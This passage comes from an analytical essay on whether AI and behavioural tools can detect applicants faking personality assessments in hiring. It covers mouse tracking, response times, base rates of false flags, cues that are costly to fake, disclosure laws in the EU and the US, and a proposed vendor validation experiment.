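Mouse movements therefore improved on the answers alone by only a few percentage points. Even the good result on the first scale may have little to do with hesitation. The strongest movement cue was average vertical speed, which was negative for fakers and positive for honest respondents, meaning that the two groups moved in opposite directions on average. Because the answer buttons stayed in fixed positions, this cue probably recorded in part which button people clicked. Response time is a purer measure of hesitation, and it differed much less. On the first scale, fakers took 5.4 seconds per item and honest respondents took 4.7. On the second,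 the difference wasn't statistically significant. Monaro and colleagues instead suggest that the second scale failed because many of its items contain negations, which slow everyone down.

Response times are even worse at detecting faking on short questionnaires. Röhner and Holden (2021), in *Challenging response latencies in faking detection*, tested the idea that people trying to look good give flattering answers faster than unflattering ones. Earlier studies had supported it, but nearly all used at least 60 items and usually warned people that faking might be detected. Röhner and Holden used scales of 12 and 16 items and gave no warning. The expected pattern appeared in people faking high extraversion, but not in the other three faking groups. The researchers could analyse only 20 of the 76 people who faked high extraversion, because the method compares each person's high and low answers,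 and someone who fakes every item gives no low ones.

Supporters of mouse tracking make much bolder claims. *The Detection of Malingering* reports up to 96% accuracy in identifying people feigning depression. An editorial, *Deception in Court*, repeats the argument that people can't consciously control these movements, which would make the method almost impossible to fool. But the P300 test also seemed to measure something automatic until researchers taught people to beat it. To support the claim about mouse movements, researchers would have to tell people what the software records, let them practise, and test them again. An applicant might also avoid mouse tracking by answering with a keyboard or letting an AI agent fill in the form.

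### What is a flag worth?

In most of these experiments, roughly half of the answers were faked. The share can be much smaller in real life, and a flag is then more likely to be a false alarm.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are concealing something serious. A detector catches 70% of them (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the honest applicants (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
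| 50 who conceal something | 35 | 15 |
| 950 honest applicants | 95 | 855 |

Only 35 of the 130 flags (27%) are right. If half of the applicants were concealing something, 87.5% of the same detector's flags would be right.

The answer therefore depends on what counts as faking. Monaro and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of job applicants make themselves look better than they are, and a study in which up to 63% admitted to faking on personality tests. If 30% of applicants fake, about three-quarters of those flagged would be faking. But an employer who rejected everyone flagged would turn away more than a quarter of all applicants, many of them for mild exaggeration.

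An employer who rejects the 130 people in the original example turns away nearly three honest applicants for every concealer. It would do better to use the flag as a reason to check further. A second test that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes would flag about 25 of the 35 concealers again and about 10 of the 95 honest people. About 72% of the people flagged by both tests would be concealers, but half of all the concealers would have got through. Unrelated mistakes are hard to guarantee, because an anxious honest person could set off both tests.

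Detectors can also flag honest people as fakers. In Monaro and colleagues' experiment, most of the information for detecting faking came from how flattering the answers were, but people who really are patient and reliable can give flattering answers honestly. If a detector flags these people more often than others, removing everyone it flags will make the shortlist worse. A vendor should therefore report how often its detector flags honest people who score high on the trait being assessed.

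Another reason for caution is that a faking detector might count as a lie detector under Massachusetts law. The state bans employers from using lie detectors and defines them broadly enough to include devices and written tests that purport to assess honesty.

### Training on faked examples

A classifier trained only on honest people may rely on the cues that applicants change. Training it on people who are faking lets it learn which cues still work. Such training probably helped the game-show algorithm and Uncapher and colleagues' brain decoder.

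The weakness of this approach is that people fake in different ways. In the seven datasets that Röhner and colleagues analysed, the item that best identified people faking high conscientiousness was about wasting time before settling down to work. After three practice rounds, the best item was about never seeming able to get organised. For people faking low conscientiousness without practice, it was about keeping commitments. On this scale, the items most useful for detecting faked high scores were largely unrelated to those most useful for detecting faked low scores.

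In *Faking in Self‐Report Personality Scales*, Röhner, Schütz and Ziegler (2025) asked fakers what they had done. The researchers identified 22 general behaviours and 13 more specific ones in 533 accounts, and people combined these behaviours in many ways. Some played the role of an ideal candidate, and some took steps to avoid detection. The researchers say that after more than a century of trying, nobody has found a valid way to detect or prevent faking with high accuracy.

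Developers also need to know the true traits of the people who fake. They can measure volunteers' traits when nothing is at stake, then offer a reward for a high score, much as Kecht and colleagues did with cooperativeness. The model would then be trained on examples of volunteers faking for a small reward. Applicants who want a job, share advice and use chatbots may fake differently, so developers would have to collect new examples regularly.

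### Preferring cues that are costly to change

The cue that works best on honest people isn't always the best one to use on applicants. Suppose the number of positive words correlates 0.40 with a trait among honest people, and a second, harder-to-change cue correlates 0.25. Faking adds unrelated variation to the first cue, with three times the variance of the honest differences. Its correlation falls to

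r = 0.40 / √(1 + 3) = 0.20

The second cue stays at 0.25 and is now the better of the two. A developer who tests only on honest volunteers will choose the first cue instead.

The Kenyan phone experiment supports this approach. When people could see the formula, a model that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change made smaller errors than one that did not. Details about past work may also be hard to fake if applicants expect someone to check them.

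Unexpected questions are another way to make lying harder. *The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and mouse dynamics* (Monaro, Gamberini and Sartori, 2017) used them to catch people claiming a false identity. Someone who has memorised a false date of birth may still have to work out the matching star sign, which most honest people know at once. Mouse movements and errors on such questions helped to separate liars from truth-tellers. A personality interviewer could similarly ask someone who describes a well-run project what went wrong in its second week.

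Applicants can get round this by finding out the questions in advance. Earlier applicants may share them, so an employer would need a large supply. An honest applicant may also have forgotten the second week, whereas an identity question has a definite answer that the person should know.

### Combining sources

A person who fools one assessor may not fool another. In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' studies, rewritten lies fooled only the judge they were meant to fool. Human readers who looked for detail could still, to some extent, tell true stories from lies meant to fool the classifier (AUC 0.61).

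This modestly supports using different kinds of judge together. But an AUC of 0.61 offers little protection, and Kleinberg and colleagues didn't test lies rewritten to fool both kinds. Someone using a chatbot could ask it for such a rewrite.

Averaging the sources can even make things worse. If two scores each correlate 0.25 with a trait and are otherwise unrelated, their average correlates about 0.34 with it. If faking turns one score into pure noise, the average correlates only 0.18, which is worse than using the intact score alone. An employer needs to know which sources applicants can change and give those less weight.

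Words, voice and face are also less independent than they seem, because one applicant controls all three during the same ten minutes. A supervised work sample or a former manager's account adds more protection, but applicants can practise for a work sample and usually choose their own referees.

### Using observed conduct

A model can learn from what people later do at work instead of how they describe themselves. In *Behavioral Measures Improve AI Hiring*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2025) trained an algorithm to predict whether loan officers at a microfinance company would qualify for a bonus in their first year.

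Most of the inputs were still self-reports. According to a summary of the study, *Improving AI Hiring*, the three most important were self-reported risk aversion, self-reported patience and confidence in one's answers on a cognitive test. Accuracy was 65.1% with demographic information alone and rose to 69.7% when survey measures that carried no payment were added.

Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler then used the algorithm to hire people. Their registered plan, *Finding the best employees* (2021), was to train it on existing employees and match their answers anonymously to personnel records. Those employees had little reason to fake, but applicants did, so the hiring experiment tested whether the algorithm would still work when the stakes were higher. Applicants did report lower neuroticism, but the algorithm still predicted bonuses. The summary suggests that economic measures such as patience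 may be harder to manipulate than psychological ones.

This is some of the best evidence that a model can stay useful when applicants slant their answers. It doesn't show that the model would still work if applicants knew which answers raised their scores. Someone who learned that patience counted could claim to be patient. The advantage over human managers was also small. People hired by the algorithm were significantly more likely to get a bonus than those hired by managers, but only among employees still there when the company decided on bonuses. If weak performers had left sooner in the algorithm's group, its remaining employees would look better even if the algorithm hadn't chosen better people.

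A classifier can also use conduct as an input, such as how someone behaves during a trial period. Keeping up an act for three months is harder than for ten minutes, but people behave better when they know their behavior counts, as they did in Kecht and colleagues' public goods game. A trial period is therefore most useful for assessing conduct that the employer will keep watching and rewarding afterward.

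### Records made before the person knew

People can't fake for an assessment they don't expect, so old emails, posts or work records may be more trustworthy than anything an applicant writes for the employer. Text and social media activity do correlate modestly with personality.

The protection ends once people learn that employers score old posts and start curating them. An employer could use only records dated before it announced the practice, but those records become less relevant each year, and younger applicants will have none.

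Consent makes this harder, because people can't meaningfully agree to be scored without knowing about it, and once they know, they can refuse or remove the worst material. People with something to hide will refuse more often than others if there is no penalty for refusing, but consent is hardly voluntary if refusing means losing the job. For this reason, European data protection law treats workers' consent to their employers with caution. It also restricts the reuse of data collected for a different purpose.

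Covert measurement raises the same problem even during the assessment. *Do privacy assurances work?* used hidden mouse-tracking software while people answered questions about their health, including drug use, alcohol and sex. Hiding the software helped the study of honesty, but an employer that did the same would be collecting evidence against applicants who had no chance to object.

### Secrecy and what the law requires

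The Kenyan experiment showed that keeping the rule secret works to some extent. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a similar advantage. If applicants can choose between a human and an AI interviewer, their choice reveals something about their strengths. Firms that use this information without applicants' knowledge hire much more accurately, but this creates inequality between applicants. The signal would presumably weaken once applicants knew firms were using it, because they would choose whichever interviewer made them look better.

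The law increasingly rules out complete secrecy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with serious effects. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisations must explain which of a person's data they used and how, in terms that person can understand, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. If an organisation claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator decides how much it must disclose.

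The EU's AI Act also requires employers to tell job applicants when they use a high-risk AI system to make or assist a decision about them. Applicants can ask for an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties in hiring. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so employers need to confirm which date applies.

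American rules vary from place to place.

| Place | What employers must tell people | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, video interviews | That AI may analyse the video, how it works and what general characteristics it evaluates; applicants must consent | January 2020 |
| Illinois, employment decisions generally | That the employer uses AI in decisions such as hiring | January 2026 |
| New York City | At least ten business days ahead, that it will use an automated tool and which characteristics the tool will assess | Enforced since July 2023 |
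| California | Before use, how automated technology works if it replaces or largely replaces human judgment in hiring | January 2027 |

California lets businesses withhold trade secrets and information whose disclosure would weaken their ability to resist deception or fraud. None of the rules in the table requires an employer to publish its model's exact weights.

An employer can therefore often keep the formula secret, but not the fact that it is scoring people or, in many places, what it is scoring them on. Disclosure may do little harm at first, since candidates in Lakhiwal and colleagues' experiments invented less after reading a general explanation. But people can compare explanations, and disclosure removes any protection that depends on their not knowing about the assessment.

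Disclosing individual scores carries a bigger risk. Bauer and Gill (2023) report that privacy advocates and regulators increasingly want people to see their own scores. An applicant can learn little about fooling the classifier from a single score after the decision, but a score after every practice attempt gives her the kind of feedback that helped people reverse a lie classifier's verdict about half the time. An employer can explain a decision fully and still limit how often the same person retakes the test.

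### A minimum test

A buyer or regulator could ask a vendor for one experiment before accepting any claim that its classifier resists faking. The vendor would first measure several hundred volunteers' traits when nothing was at stake, using a good questionnaire and ratings from people who know them. It would also make no further changes to the classifier. A few weeks later, it would randomly assign the volunteers to three groups and give them all the same automated assessment.

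| Group | What participants know and can gain |
|---|---|
| Honest | They know that software will score them, but gain nothing from a high score |
| Motivated | They also know which job they are applying for and can win a substantial reward |
| Informed | They have the same reward, a list of the main cues, practice attempts with scores, and a chatbot |

The honest group shows how much scores change without faking. The informed group's advantage is realistic, because its members know roughly what a determined applicant could learn after the product had been in use for a year.

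The vendor should name its main ground truth before collecting any scores, and register its analysis publicly, as Pfründer and colleagues did for their attack on a lie classifier. Otherwise it could try questionnaires, friends' ratings and interviewers' impressions, and report whichever gave the best results. If it claims to predict job performance, it also needs to follow people it has scored for jobs and use their later work as the ground truth.

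For each group, the vendor should report the correlation between the scores and the ground truth, with its margin of error. It should also report how closely the ranking by score matches the ranking by ground truth, and how many of the top 10% by score belong there, because average scores alone don't show who would be hired. If the vendor also sells a faking detector, it should report how many people in the honest group the detector flags.

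For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correlation from 0.30 to 0.15, the vendor would need about 630 people in each of the three groups, or nearly 1,900 in all. Kecht and colleagues had 79 in their incentive group. A test of this size is feasible for a vendor that has processed a million interviews.
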